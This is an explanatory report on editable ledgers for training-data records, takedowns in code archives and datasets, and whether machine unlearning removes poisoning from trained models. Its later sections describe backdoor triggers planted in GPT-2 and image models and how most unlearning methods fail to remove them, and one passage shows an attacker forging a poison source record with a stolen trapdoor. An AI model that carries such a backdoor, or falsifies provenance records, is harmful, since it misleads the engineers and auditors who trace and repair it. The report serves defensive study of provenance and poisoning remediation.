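The ledger stores r openly beside the entry so anyone can repeat the calculation. The formula is the same as in the Pedersen commitment, but here somebody keeps x as a secret key, called the trapdoor, to swap one text for another.

As with the commitment, the hash equals g^(m + xr), so a new text with the number m′ keeps the same hash if its random number r′ satisfies:

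```
m′ + x·r′ = m + x·r           (mod q)
r′ = r + (m − m′) / x         (mod q)
```

The key holder needs only this one line of arithmetic, but nobody can do it without x.

For a small example, let p = 23 and g = 4. The remainders of the powers of 4 after dividing by 23 repeat every 11 steps, so q = 11. Let the trapdoor be x = 3. Then h = 18, because 4^3 = 64, which leaves 18 after dividing by 23. Suppose m = 5 stands for an entry that names a patient, stored with r = 4, and m′ = 1 stands for the word "removed". Dividing by 3 modulo 11 is the same as multiplying by 4, because 3 × 4 = 12, which leaves 1. The new random number is therefore 4 + (5 − 1) × 4 = 20, which is 9 modulo 11.

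```
m = 5, r = 4:   4^5 leaves 12,   18^4 leaves 4,    12 × 4 = 48   remainder 2
m = 1, r = 9:   4^1 leaves 4,    18^9 leaves 12,   4 × 12 = 48   remainder 2
```

The key holder overwrites the first pair with the second. The entry's hash is still 2, so every hash calculated from it stays valid.

### One edit gives away the key

The simple formula has a serious flaw. Anyone who kept the old version of the entry now has both pairs, and can rearrange the equation to find the trapdoor:

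```
x = (m − m′) / (r′ − r) = (5 − 1) / (9 − 4) = 4/5 = 3     (mod 11)
```

Dividing by 5 modulo 11 is the same as multiplying by 9, and 4 × 9 = 36, which leaves a remainder of 3. That reader can then rewrite any other entry under the same key. For instance, they can replace an entry with m = 7 and r = 2 with one that has m = 10 and r = 1, because both have the hash 16.

Real systems use numbers about 77 digits long, but a computer can still do the division easily. On a blockchain, every participant has the old version, so the first authorised removal would let all of them calculate the key, a problem cryptographers call key exposure.

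The prototype that Ateniese and colleagues built avoids this problem with a different chameleon hash, from 2004. To make an edit, the key holder picks a new secret number k and publishes k − e·x, where e is a hash of the new text. A reader who knows e still has one equation with two unknowns, k and x. Each further edit adds another equation but also another unknown k.

They also found a general way to repair simpler chameleon hashes. The ledger stores r encrypted, with a proof that r gives the right hash. Readers can check the proof without seeing the numbers they would need for the division. In one version, 12 group elements and seven numbers replace the single number r.

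Even with these repairs, the security property that Ateniese and colleagues define covers only hashes that nobody has edited yet. It doesn't rule out a stranger changing an entry again after the key holder has edited it, for example by replacing the tombstone, the notice that something was removed. Calandra and colleagues describe a stronger property, "full" collision resistance, which also protects an edited entry from being replaced with any text that the key holder hasn't already matched to its hash.

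### The first editable ledger

In the 2017 design, the chameleon hash covers a whole block of transactions. To edit a block, the key holder calculates a new r and broadcasts the new version, which everyone else is supposed to adopt. The key holder can also remove a block by editing the block after it to point to the block before it.

Computers already on the network can compare the new version with their old copies, but those that join later find no sign of a change. Ateniese and colleagues designed it this way so that nobody could learn about the ledger's past from its present state.

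In their tests on a private copy of Bitcoin's software, editing a block of up to 2,000 transactions took less than 15 milliseconds, excluding disk writes. But a single computer held the entire key. For ledgers without one trusted owner, they proposed dividing the key among several parties, who would calculate r′ together without any of them seeing the whole key. They didn't time this, and they warned that it might be slow with more than about 200 parties.

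### Choosing who may edit

A single key that can rewrite any block gives its holder far more power than they need to correct one line. *Fine-Grained and Controlled Rewriting in Blockchains* (Derler, Samelin and colleagues, 2019) describes a scheme in which whoever writes an entry decides who may edit it later. For example, the writer might require the editor to be both a data protection officer and a board member.

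The policy-based chameleon hash combines two ordinary chameleon hashes. One uses a long-term trapdoor that all potential editors have, and the other uses a trapdoor that the writer creates separately for each entry. The writer encrypts this second trapdoor so that only people with the right attributes can decrypt it. An editor needs both trapdoors, so permission to edit one entry doesn't extend to the others. With a policy listing 64 attributes, each routine operation took well under a second on a laptop.

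Derler and colleagues wanted original and edited entries to be impossible to tell apart, even if someone later stole the editors' keys. This helps privacy somewhat, since a visible mark would show readers which entries once held something sensitive. It doesn't help against people with an old copy, who can compare the two versions as they could with LAION's lists of images.

Letting the writer of an entry choose the policy for who can edit it is also risky, because the writer may be the attacker. Someone who planted illegal material is unlikely to authorise anyone else to remove it. *Redactable Blockchain in the Permissionless Setting* (Deuber, Magri and Thyagarajan, 2019) makes this objection to an earlier scheme with writer-chosen policies, and it seems to apply here too. A developer can avoid the problem by writing every entry in its own log, but it then decides who can edit the evidence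 about itself.

### Deciding by vote

Deuber and colleagues did without a trapdoor altogether. In their version of Bitcoin, the miners, who compete to add blocks, vote on each removal:

1. Anyone can propose a removal by paying a fee and publishing hashes of the old transaction and its replacement.
2. Miners inspect both versions. Those who agree include a vote in the blocks they produce.
3. The removal passes if more than half of the next 1,024 blocks contain a vote for it.
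4. Everyone replaces the transaction but keeps the hash of the old one, and the block keeps its old Merkle root beside the new one.

Anyone who checks the chain later will find that the new root doesn't match the next block, so they then check that the old root does and that the removal received enough votes. The rules let miners remove data but not replace it, and they protect the parts of a transaction that control money. A majority could therefore delete a true statement but couldn't replace it with a false one.

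People who still have a copy of their data can use the old hash to prove that the network removed it. Anyone can also use the hash to test guesses about what was removed, so for personal data it has all the problems of a plain hash.

The team simulated 50,000 blocks, about a year of Bitcoin. With 5,000 removals, checking the chain took less than 3% longer than with none. Bitcoin adds a block about every ten minutes, so the 1,024-block vote takes around a week, while platforms covered by the US TAKE IT DOWN Act have 48 hours to remove an intimate image. Voting on child abuse images would be worse, because miners would have to look at material they are forbidden by law to possess, and the proposal would tell everyone where to find it.

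### Identifying the editor

*Accountable Fine-grained Blockchain Rewriting in the Permissionless Setting* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2021) addresses the risk that editors will change an entry "from good to bad". Its scheme keeps the trapdoors but requires each editor to sign the change, so anyone can link the change to the editor's public key. A committee grants the right to edit. Each member holds a share of the master key, and the members replace these shares whenever someone joins or leaves.

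An editor could still try to avoid blame by selling a device that edits entries for anyone who buys it. The public can find out which committees granted the device's editing rights by testing which specially encrypted messages it can decrypt.

The scheme uses the simple chameleon formula with a fresh trapdoor for each entry. Anyone with both versions of an edited entry can work out its trapdoor using the division shown earlier, though this doesn't put anyone else's entries at risk. From then on, the entry's protection depends on the signature rather than the hash.

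Tian and colleagues tested the design on ten simulated computers with ten blocks of 100 transactions each. Any three members of a five-person committee could recover the master key. In this test, the design added almost no overhead to checking the chain, but the test was far too small to show how committees would work on a large public network.

Other researchers tried to limit the editors' power in advance. In *ReTRACe*, Panwar, Vishwanathan and Misra (2021) added a way to withdraw editing rights, which they said existing schemes lacked. *Redactable Blockchain Solutions for IoT* (2024), a review of the field, describes KERB, a scheme that financially penalises editors who misbehave.

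| Design | Who may edit | What trace remains | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ateniese and colleagues | The holder of the trapdoor, or several people who share it | None for newcomers | Under 15 milliseconds per block, with one key holder |
| Derler and colleagues | Anyone who meets the policy set by the entry's writer | None | Under a second per operation |
| Deuber and colleagues | A majority of the voting blocks | The old hash and the votes | About a week of voting, and under 3% more checking time |
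| Tian and colleagues | People authorised by a committee | The editor's signature | Almost no extra checking time, on ten simulated computers |

### What happens to a training data record

If the developer in the earlier example of four documents under one root had logged the third document's full text under a chameleon hash, they could replace the text with "removed" and keep the same hash. This is ideal for an honest removal, because the root would not change and the fourth document would remain provable.

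But the root would also stay the same after a dishonest edit. An outsider who saved the 32-byte root of an ordinary log can detect a change to any of a billion entries. To detect changes in a log of chameleon hashes, they would need to save a separate fingerprint of every entry, which would take up about 124 gigabytes for Olmo 3's final mix.

Suppose an attacker poisons pages on one website and the developer's log correctly records their source. In the small example, let m = 5 now stand for "source: the attacker's site" and m = 1 for "source: a local newspaper". If the attacker steals the trapdoor, they can replace 5 with 1, using r = 9, and the hash is still 2. When engineers later trace the poison, they find the newspaper listed as its source. They delete the newspaper's articles, perhaps accuse its staff, and continue training on the attacker's pages.

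An employee with the trapdoor key could do the same to hide a mistake. If the developer holds the key, the record is no better as evidence against the developer than an ordinary file. The record is also less useful to an honest developer, because nobody can distinguish an original entry from an edited one. If the developer is accused of inventing an entry, it can't use the hash to prove that the entry was there from the start.

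Old copies are also a problem, because participants learn about a removal when they receive the new version and can save the old entry first. For this reason, *GDPR-Compliant Use of Blockchain for Secure Usage Logs* (2021) concludes that such ledgers can't guarantee privacy. Ateniese and colleagues accept that nobody can recall information from a widely copied database, but they argue that a participant who wants to obey the law can at least delete the old copy and keep using the ledger, which is impossible with an immutable design. This helps a company facing an audit but does little for the person whose data is in circulation.

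The old version also still matches the hash. In the small example, the pair 5 and 4 will always give 2. Somebody who kept the old version could present it as the current entry, and the hash alone would not show which version is newer. Calandra and colleagues call this a reversion attack and attribute it to the lack of version control.

The developer has to choose all this before the first entry, because it can't add a trapdoor to an entry it has already hashed with SHA-256. Ateniese and colleagues say that converting an existing blockchain would mean rebuilding every block. Rebuilding a training log would produce new roots that don't match the ones outsiders had saved. If the developer loses its only copy of the trapdoor, it can no longer rewrite the ledger.

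### Split keys, votes and logged edits

The usual protection against key theft is to split the key into shares, so that a thief has to steal several. A developer, a regulator and an independent auditor could each hold one, and all three would have to agree to an edit. This protects against one dishonest employee, but Calandra and colleagues warn that holders who conspire may be able to misuse the key without being detected or identified. An urgent removal also has to wait for the slowest holder to agree.

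Another option is to keep the key from the developer entirely and give it to an outside body. *GDPR-Compliant Use of Blockchain* objects that there may be little reason to use a blockchain if people have to trust a key holder. Ateniese and colleagues had already replied to a similar point by comparing the key holder to a financial regulator, which can intervene in a stock exchange but doesn't run it. This seems a reasonable answer for training data. The developer could add entries but not rewrite them, which would preserve most of the protection against a developer falsifying its own record.

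Voting removes the need for a secret. One system that Calandra and colleagues describe publishes the trapdoor in the ledger and relies on participants to accept only edits approved by vote. But a vote needs many independent participants, and a developer's own log has only one writer. Outsiders have no obvious reason to spend time judging its deletions.

The most useful safeguard is to record every edit to the ledger, with the date, the reason and the approvers' signatures, in a second log that nobody can rewrite. Readers could then identify the current version and question suspicious changes. But someone who stole editing access would not record their edits. To detect those edits, the second log would also need to hold a value that changes whenever a ledger entry does, such as a salted SHA-256 hash of each entry.

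At that point, the chameleon hash is almost unnecessary. A permanent log of salted hashes already lets the developer delete the text from ordinary storage, and it has no trapdoor that somebody could steal.

Ateniese and colleagues rejected storing only hashes in the ledger, arguing that someone would still have to keep the data safe elsewhere, that a hash proves the data once existed, and that even descriptions of data can reveal private details. The first objection applies to training data anyway, because it is too large to store in the ledger. Destroying the salt answers the second. The third is harder to answer, since people will sometimes type a name into a field meant for a licence or a date. Developers can keep those fields off-chain too, but if some text has to be in the ledger, it makes sense to make only that text editable and leave the hashes and dates fixed.

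### Prototypes and patents

The closest use in machine learning that Calandra and colleagues report is in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model on their own data and send in only their updates to the model. One system for industrial sensors records these updates in encrypted form on a permissioned blockchain. Servers check the updates and combine them. If a server finds a poisoned or outdated update, it uses a trapdoor to replace or cancel the entry. In tests, the model remained accurate and the ledger took up less space than an immutable one.

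It is less clear that this protects the model. A poisoned update in the log does no harm if the server leaves it out when combining the others. Editing the log also won't remove an update from the model if the server has already included it. Investigators might want the poisoned update as evidence, and the operator of the server that failed to catch it would have a motive to erase it and the key to do so. Editing makes more sense when an update has accidentally revealed someone's private data.

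Outside machine learning, the consultancy Accenture took up the idea early, working with Ateniese and colleagues on a prototype for private business ledgers. Several parties could hold parts of the key, and all of them had to agree to an edit. Each edit left a permanent "scar" on the block. Accenture also obtained US patents, including *Distributed key secret for rewritable blockchain* (2017), which covers a key held in portions, and *Rewritable blockchain* (2018), which covers a key held by one trusted party. Both cover edits that leave evidence of tampering and edits that don't, so a buyer would need to ask which kind a system allows.

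Accenture's prototype and patents, which Derler and colleagues cited as practical adoption, don't show that anyone relied on the technology. In 2025, Calandra and colleagues wrote that many of these technologies were still at the research or prototype stage, with few real-world implementations to test their security. Many of the designs would also require major changes to Bitcoin or Ethereum, and the rules for who can edit and when remain unclear.

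## How do working append-only archives handle takedowns?

Software Heritage, a public archive of source code, describes itself as append-only, yet its staff delete material when they accept a legal request. They can do this without a trapdoor because one institution runs the archive, keeps the files in ordinary storage and knows who runs the official mirrors. Public transparency logs have no comparable way to remove a single entry, so their operators rely on keeping harmful material out. Bitcoin's users can't delete data from everyone's copy of the ledger, and in 2026 they failed to agree on a limit to what people can add.

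### Deleting a repository

Software Heritage copies public code and its development history from sites such as GitHub. The French research institute Inria is legally responsible for the archive. Software Heritage's *Alterations of the Software Architecture Archive* states the aim to "store facts forever" but also explains how staff remove them.

The archive is a Merkle structure in which each identifier is a hash of what is beneath it. A file's identifier depends on its contents, and a directory's depends on the files it lists. A revision, which is one saved version of the project, is above the directory, and a snapshot of the whole repository is above the revision. The origin, at the top, is the web address where the archive found the code.

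If staff cut one file out of a directory, the directory's identifier would change, and so would those of the revision and the snapshot. For this reason, Software Heritage's *Removal algorithm* supports removing only whole origins and snapshots. A removal takes five steps:

1. The software lists everything it can reach from the origin.
2. It keeps any object that another project also uses, along with everything beneath that object.
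3. Staff approve the deletion of the rest, and the software saves an encrypted copy.
4. The software deletes those objects from every database, file store and index that Software Heritage controls.
5. It checks whether newly archived code refers to anything it has just deleted. If so, it restores everything and staff have to start again.

Unlike the earlier log of four documents, Software Heritage has no single root over the whole archive, so staff can remove one repository without affecting the proofs for the others. After the removal, no remaining object refers to a missing one, so the remaining hashes stay valid.

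The second step prevents a takedown of one project from deleting, say, the text of a standard licence that thousands of others include. It also limits what a privacy request can achieve. Suppose Alice's repository contains a file with her home address, and Bob has copied the repository. If Alice asks for only her own repository to be removed, the archive keeps the file because Bob's copy refers to it.

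Software Heritage says its data model could also allow staff to delete the contents of a single file. The directory would still list the file's hash, so nothing above it would have to change.

### Changing a name without changing the hash

Software Heritage can display a new name or email address for people who want only their name changed, but it will keep their data indefinitely. Its *Content policy* says the archive "cannot alter or delete data in the software development history", because systems such as Git, which programmers use to track changes, are designed to keep an immutable record.

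The stored revision still contains the old name, and software replaces it whenever someone views the page. The revision's hash covers the original name, so rebuilding the project's Git history with the new name may fail. The replacement applies only to revisions and releases, so a name inside a source file stays as it was.

The policy overstates the technical obstacle, since the removal tool deletes revisions along with the rest of a repository. Software Heritage can't, however, change a name inside a revision and keep the same hash. The European Data Protection Board has rejected technical impossibility as an excuse for blockchains. But Software Heritage says its work is a task in the public interest, and the GDPR makes an exception for public-interest archives if erasure would seriously impair their purpose. It isn't obvious that hiding a former name while storing it forever satisfies the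 law.

### What remains after a takedown

The encrypted copy from the third step, called a recovery bundle, lets staff undo a mistaken removal. In the example setup in Software Heritage's *Using swh-alter*, opening a bundle requires one of two legal officers and two system administrators with hardware keys. Setting an expiry date for the bundle is optional. Until someone destroys the bundle, a copy of the removed repository still exists, which would be a serious problem if the repository contained child abuse images.

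The split key may also offer less protection than it appears to. Software Heritage's *How to process takedown requests* includes an instruction, for a test period, to save the complete decryption key in the same folder as the bundle. While staff follow it, anyone who can read that folder can open the bundle without anyone else's help.

Software Heritage's closest equivalent to a tombstone is a removal notice, which it sends to its mirrors rather than putting in the repository's old place in the archive. According to *Source code for swh.alter.notifications* (2024), the notice contains a case identifier, the reason, what the staff were asked to remove and the identifiers of everything they deleted.

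A list of removed content can help an abuser find it, as LAION's list of deleted links could have. Software Heritage's *Takedown notices on mirrors* gives the example of a repository created to publish a victim's private details. After the main archive deletes it, an abuser with the list could still fetch the files from a mirror. Keeping the list secret wouldn't prevent this, because anyone can compare two of the archive's public exports and see which origins were removed. Software Heritage therefore assumes the information is public and focuses on getting mirrors to hide the files quickly.

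### Hide first, decide later

When a notice arrives, the mirror's software hides every listed object and marks it "decision pending", so the mirror doesn't need a lawyer available on the day of the takedown. The operator then deletes the objects, hides them permanently or makes them visible again. Software Heritage tells the operator the general reason for the takedown, such as a copyright violation, but doesn't forward the request, because that would breach the requester's privacy.

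Mirrors can refuse takedowns because they operate under different laws, and Software Heritage wants to preserve code wherever it lawfully can. Software Heritage says it would not have deleted youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos, as GitHub once did. But someone who gets material removed in France may have to ask again in another country.

It isn't clear how many mirrors use the automatic system. The mirror policy still says that the tools are unavailable and that staff will notify operators by email, although *Using swh-alter* now explains how to run the tools.

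Software Heritage also tries to limit the number of copies it doesn't know about. Its *Ethical Charter for using the archive data* asks researchers to publish identifiers that point to the archive instead of redistributing large parts of it.

### Opting out of The Stack

The Stack v2, the best-known AI dataset built from the archive, follows that advice. BigCode, a research collaboration led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, made it to train models that write code. The dataset contains file identifiers, and users fetch the contents from Software Heritage. Software Heritage (2023) had asked developers, in its conditions for training on the archive, to publish these identifiers and, where possible, to let authors exclude their code before training began.

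*StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes how BigCode let people opt out of its training data. BigCode announced the planned training run on X, let people look up their repositories with a tool called "Am I in The Stack", and gave them until November 20, 2023 to opt out. It then removed 1,561 repositories (22,066 files) belonging to 91 users and organisations. More than 500 million code files remained in the largest training set.

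According to BigCode's *Datasets*, the project stores each valid request so that the code stays out of future versions. This works like the private blocklist described earlier, except that it identifies repositories by owner. It can miss copies, since an open licence lets anyone put the code in another repository. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023) acknowledges that such copies are hard to eliminate.

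If a programmer opts out, BigCode drops the identifiers for their code from the next version of the dataset, but the code stays in Software Heritage. If Software Heritage deletes the code in a takedown, the identifiers may stay in the dataset, but new users should no longer be able to download the files.

Neither step changes copies that people have already downloaded. The Turing Way reports 50,200 downloads of the first version of The Stack by May 3, 2023. Under Hugging Face's *Terms of Use for The Stack v2*, users agree to replace their copy with the most recent usable version. They must also share a username and email address, and anyone who wants the contents in bulk needs an agreement with Software Heritage and Inria. The maintainers can therefore contact users but still depend on them to delete the old files.

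The old version can also remain available. In *Legal issue(s)*, a programmer with the username arborelia complained that BigCode had removed their code from version 2.1 while Hugging Face was still distributing version 2.0.1. BigCode had trained its own model, StarCoder2, on the older version. An opt-out that arrived after the training deadline could improve the next dataset but had no effect on that model.

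Hugging Face released the newest version, The Stack v3, in 2026 with file contents rather than only identifiers, so a deletion at Software Heritage no longer affects the dataset. The maintainers remove opted-out repositories before each patch release, but another user has already uploaded a copy of the training set, and those releases won't update that copy.

Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* also describes 28.3 billion "stubs", which are entries for files whose contents aren't in the full corpus. They look like tombstones but mark files that were too large, not text or in a format the software couldn't identify. Each stub gives the file's path so that users can find it on GitHub and download it themselves. This helps with a missing PDF, but a stub for an opted-out file would direct people to the content its author wanted removed.

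### Logs that never held the file

Transparency logs avoid most takedowns by not storing the software or websites they describe. Sigstore's Rekor, a log for checking who signed a piece of software, holds signed metadata. The Go checksum database records the name, version and hash of each package written in the Go programming language. If a package turns out to be malicious, the site hosting it can delete the code without changing the log. Certificate Transparency logs hold whole certificates, but these consist mostly of domain names and cryptographic keys.

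A Rekor entry can include a signer's email address, and the name of a Go package often includes its author's username. Chainguard's *An Introduction to Rekor* compares the log to a bulletin board from which nobody can remove a post. In Sectigo's podcast *Public Certificates and the GDPR Right to Be Forgotten* (2023), the certificate company's compliance chief discussed the same conflict between the right to erasure and the permanence of public certificates.

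These logs can't simply adopt Software Heritage's procedure, because each has a single root over all its entries. Sigsum (2022), a similar log for signatures, is designed to stay secure even if an attacker controls the log's servers and signing key. It would not meet that goal if an operator could delete entries unnoticed.

Operators of certificate logs have the cruder option of shutting down a whole log once every certificate in it has expired, because they usually divide logs by expiry date. But outsiders may have copied the log by then. Sigstore's maintainers even encourage copying for research, and *Announcing the Sigstore Transparency Log Research Dataset* (Blauzvern and Martin-Jones) describes a public database of the log's entries. Deleting an email address from the log would not remove it from that database.

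### Bitcoin's dispute over stored data

Bitcoin's ledger stores the data itself. In 2018, Roman Matzutt and colleagues reported more than 1,600 files in it, nearly all text or images. Some contained links to child sexual abuse material. Participants can delete old blocks from their own disks after checking them, but somebody has to keep those blocks so that new participants can check the ledger from the beginning.

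In October 2025 the developers of Bitcoin Core, the most widely used Bitcoin software, greatly relaxed its default 83-byte limit on one type of data output. Opponents responded by proposing BIP-110. According to *ReducedData Temporary Softfork (BIP-110/RDTS)*, it would have made the 83-byte limit binding for about a year and restricted most other outputs to 34 bytes. Supporters wanted to keep out what they considered spam. In *A Layman's Guide to BIP-110*, Lopp (2026) called the plan a "misguided and risky overreaction".

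The proposal needed support from 55% of the blocks in a 2,016-block period but got just under 2.5%. On August 8, 2026, the computers enforcing it began rejecting blocks that didn't signal support, which split them off from the rest of the network. Their chain grew by two blocks while the main chain grew by 134, and then the only miner on their chain stopped.

The next day, in *BIP 110*, Atack (2026) asked Bitcoin's developers to mark the proposal as closed. One participant objected that an estimated 18,000 computers were still enforcing it. Another replied that the network had clearly rejected it, although some supporters were discussing a separate version of Bitcoin. At the time of that exchange, the main chain had no such limit.

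BIP-110 wouldn't have removed any of the files that Matzutt and colleagues found, because it applied only to new data. It might not have stopped people from adding similar links, since many web addresses fit into 83 bytes. Larger files would have been harder to store, but people could still have split them up.

### One operator and a list of copies

| Archive | Who can remove something | What outsiders can see | Which copies change |
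|---|---|---|---|
| Software Heritage | Its staff, after a legal request | Missing origins, by comparing exports | Its own, then mirrors that agree |
| The Stack | Its maintainers, after an opt-out | Differences between versions | New versions, and old ones if users update |
| Transparency logs | Nobody, for a single entry | A deletion would break the proofs | None |
| Bitcoin | Each participant, on their own disk | Usually nothing | Only that participant's |

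Software Heritage's list of mirrors is probably the most useful part of its system for a developer handling training data. Software Heritage can hide a file on a participating mirror before the mirror's operator has studied the case, whereas LAION could only post a public notice. A developer could require every team and contractor that receives its data to accept the same arrangement.

Having one accountable operator also makes removal much faster than a vote among thousands of strangers. Alice knows where to send her request, and she can complain to the French data protection regulator if Inria refuses. But everyone has to trust the staff not to abuse this power. If staff deleted a repository to protect a colleague, the remaining hashes would all still be valid. Someone who compared the exports would notice that the repository was missing, but could not tell from the hashes whether anyone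 had made a legal request.

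## Does deleting the data repair a model already trained on it?

Deleting training data doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. If Software Heritage takes down a repository, a model that BigCode trained on that code still has the same parameters, the numbers that determine what it writes. To repair the model, the developer has to train it again without the data or alter the finished model. Retraining works only if the developer has found nearly all the bad data, and the methods of altering a model that take less computation often leave some of the damage. Many of these methods also require a copy of the bad data, so a developer who destroys every copy first may be unable to use them.

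### Why the model stays the same

During training, software gives the model a batch of examples, measures how badly the model predicts them, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Each document slightly changes billions of parameters that all the other documents also change, so no part of the finished model corresponds to a particular document.

The developer can't undo those nudges by subtracting them, as a toy model with one parameter shows. The parameter is the model's prediction of a number, and training moves it halfway towards each example in turn. It starts at 0 and the examples are 10, 10, 40 and 10, where an attacker planted the 40:

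```
with the 40:      0 → 5 → 7.5 → 23.75 → 16.875
without the 40:   0 → 5 → 7.5 → 8.75
```

Deleting the 40 from the disk leaves the model's prediction at 16.875, whereas training without the 40 would have given 8.75. The 40 raised the prediction by 16.25 when the model trained on it, but subtracting 16.25 now gives 0.625, which is as far from 8.75 as 16.875 is. The subtraction overcorrects because the last example had already removed half of the 40's effect. A real training run has many thousands of steps, and each depends on all the steps before it.

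### Training again without the bad data

*MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025), a comparison of 23 unlearning methods for image models, defines unlearning as exact if the resulting model is statistically indistinguishable from one trained only on the remaining data. Approximate unlearning only has to come close. Under one definition, the chance that unlearning produces a model in any given set is at most e^ε times the chance that retraining does, plus δ. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, any outcome is at most about 11% more likely than it would be after retraining. Most methods for large neural networks have no such guarantee, so researchers have to test how well they work.

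Retraining from scratch without the bad data removes its influence completely, but costs as much as training the original model. A developer that saved regular copies of the model, and a record of the order in which it used the data, could restart from a copy made before the first bad document. This avoids most of the retraining if the poison was in the fine-tuning data, the small set of examples that developers use to adapt a model after its main training. It avoids almost none if an attacker added 250 documents to shuffled web data, because the first would appear, on average, about 0.4% of the way through training.

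Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a cheaper exact method in 2021, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training):

1. The developer divides the data into separate parts, or shards, and trains a different model on each.
2. It feeds each model its shard in slices and saves a copy of the model after each slice.
3. To answer a question, it runs all the models and combines their answers, for example by a vote.
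4. To remove a document, it looks up the shard and slice, returns to the copy saved just before that slice, and retrains that one model from there.

With 100 shards, removing one document takes at most 1% of the compute needed for full retraining. But if 250 poisoned documents were scattered at random, about 92 of the 100 shards would contain at least one. With 1,000 shards, the developer would have to retrain only about 221 models, but each would have learned from a thousandth of the data. That might be enough for a simple classifier but hardly for a language model, and running 1,000 models to answer each question would be far too expensive.

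The developer could instead put all the documents from one website in the same shard. An attacker who controlled a single site could then affect only one model, and the developer would know which one to retrain. To do this, the developer needs a reliable record of each document's source before training begins.

### Eight methods given every poisoned sample

Approximate methods try to get a similar result for a fraction of the cost. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight of them under generous conditions. Each method received the complete list of poisoned samples and could use up to 10% of the computing power of the original training. The methods take several approaches:

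- Gradient descent continues ordinary training on the remaining data. A noisy version adds random changes at each step.
- Two methods work only on the model's last layers. CFk continues to train them on the remaining data, and EUk retrains them from scratch.
- Gradient ascent trains in reverse, adjusting the parameters so that the model predicts the forget set worse. NegGrad+ combines this with ordinary training on the remaining data.
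- SCRUB trains the model to disagree with its old self on the forget set and to agree with it on everything else.
- Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) finds parameters that matter far more for the forget set than for the rest, and shrinks them.

Pawelczyk and colleagues used two small models. One sorted the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, into ten classes such as cats and lorries. The other, a version of the language model GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. In most tests they poisoned 1.5% of the data.

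The experiments used four kinds of poison. Indiscriminate poison lowers a model's overall accuracy, while targeted poison makes it misclassify particular images chosen by the attacker. The third kind planted a backdoor in GPT-2, so that a trigger word such as "Disney" in a review determined how the model classified the review. The fourth was random noise, which does no noticeable harm but lets researchers test whether a model still carries traces of its training data.

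For the indiscriminate attack, the team altered up to 1,250 images. These are the results for 1,250, after the longest unlearning runs:

| Model | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|
| Poisoned, before unlearning | 69.6% |
| Retrained without the poisoned images | 89.2% |
| Gradient descent | 86.7% |
| SCRUB | 84.2% |
| CFk | 63.8% |
| EUk | 43.3% |
| Gradient ascent or NegGrad+ | 10% |

Gradient descent repaired most of the damage. SCRUB recovered nearly three-quarters of the lost accuracy, according to Pawelczyk and colleagues' own figures, although they write that it "completely fails" against this kind of poison. CFk and EUk left the model less accurate than the poison had. Random guessing among ten classes would give 10% accuracy.

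None of the methods fully removed the targeted poison or the backdoor. Gradient ascent reduced the targeted poison in the image model but didn't help GPT-2 in the same way. Gradient descent, which had done best against indiscriminate poison, usually failed against targeted poison even though the model's overall accuracy looked good. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would have thought the repair had worked.

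### Looking for leftover noise

The noise test looks for traces that don't show up in the model's behaviour. The researchers add random noise to some training images and save a copy of the noise, ξ. After unlearning, they take the clean version of each image and calculate g, the change to its pixels that would increase the model's error fastest. They then measure how closely the two line up:

```
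score = ⟨g, ξ⟩ / (ε × ‖g‖)
```

Here ε is the strength of the noise, and the top line multiplies g and ξ pixel by pixel and sums the results. The scores average zero if the model never learned from the noise, as they would for fresh noise, and more than zero if the model was trained on it. The researchers set a threshold that only 1% of scores for fresh noise would exceed. After perfect unlearning, only 1% of scores for the old noise should exceed it.

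None of the eight methods passed this test on both models. Most had done well on the usual check, a membership inference attack, which uses how well the model predicts an example to guess whether it was in the training data. An auditor who used only that check could have approved models that still contained traces of the data. Pawelczyk and colleagues conclude that the methods are not yet "ready for prime time", although the models they tested are tiny by current standards.

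One of two proposed explanations is that poison moves the model's parameters further than ordinary data does, so a short repair can't move them back. To test this, researchers trained a simple classifier on features from the image model, with and without the poison. Removing the poison changed the classifier's parameters much more than removing the same kind of ordinary samples.

The other explanation is that poison moves the parameters in a direction that ordinary data hardly affects. Suppose the toy model had a second parameter that mattered only when a trigger appeared. Ordinary examples never contain the trigger, so further training on them would not change that parameter. The team found that, in a simple linear model, ordinary training steps were nearly at right angles to the change needed to remove the poison. They conclude that a complete repair has to use the poisoned samples. They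 tested both explanations only on these simpler models, so one or both might not hold for a large language model.

Gradient ascent does use the samples, but it can still go wrong, as Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) explain in *Ascent Fails to Forget*. Suppose someone asks a developer to remove 1,000 ordinary images chosen at random. A model retrained without them would classify them about as well as any other new images. By a standard formula, the chance that its accuracy on them differs from its general accuracy by five percentage points or more is at most 1.3%. Making the original model fail on those images therefore moves it further from the retrained one. In the paper's experiments, most runs of gradient ascent either barely changed the model or broke it. Some runs succeeded on a small random set, but only with the right settings and if somebody knew when to stop.

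This objection matters most for personal data, since people's deleted pages usually resemble the pages that remain. It matters less for poison, because a model that never saw the poison should not do what the attacker wanted. But the developer still has to decide how much to change the model.

### When some of the poison is missing

Developers rarely have a complete list of poisoned samples. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, tested what happens when developers find only some of them. The researchers put a small white patch in the corner of 500 CIFAR-10 images, 1% of the training set, and gave all 500 the same wrong label. The model learned to give that label to any image with the patch.

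They then removed some of the 500 poisoned images and retrained the model from scratch. The backdoor still worked even when they removed 400. Retraining had eliminated the influence of the deleted images, as intended, but the remaining data still contained 100 poisoned ones.

SSD did much better on this attack. It largely removed the backdoor when Goel and colleagues gave it only 50 of the 500 images. This worked because a few parameters linked the patch to the wrong label, and shrinking them broke the link. But SSD also reduced the model's accuracy on other CIFAR-10 images by about nine percentage points.

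SSD failed completely when the team instead swapped the labels on half the cats and half the dogs, which altered 10% of the training set. The swap seems to have affected many parameters a little, leaving no obvious ones to shrink. Retraining worked better, and its results improved steadily as the team removed more of the mislabelled images.

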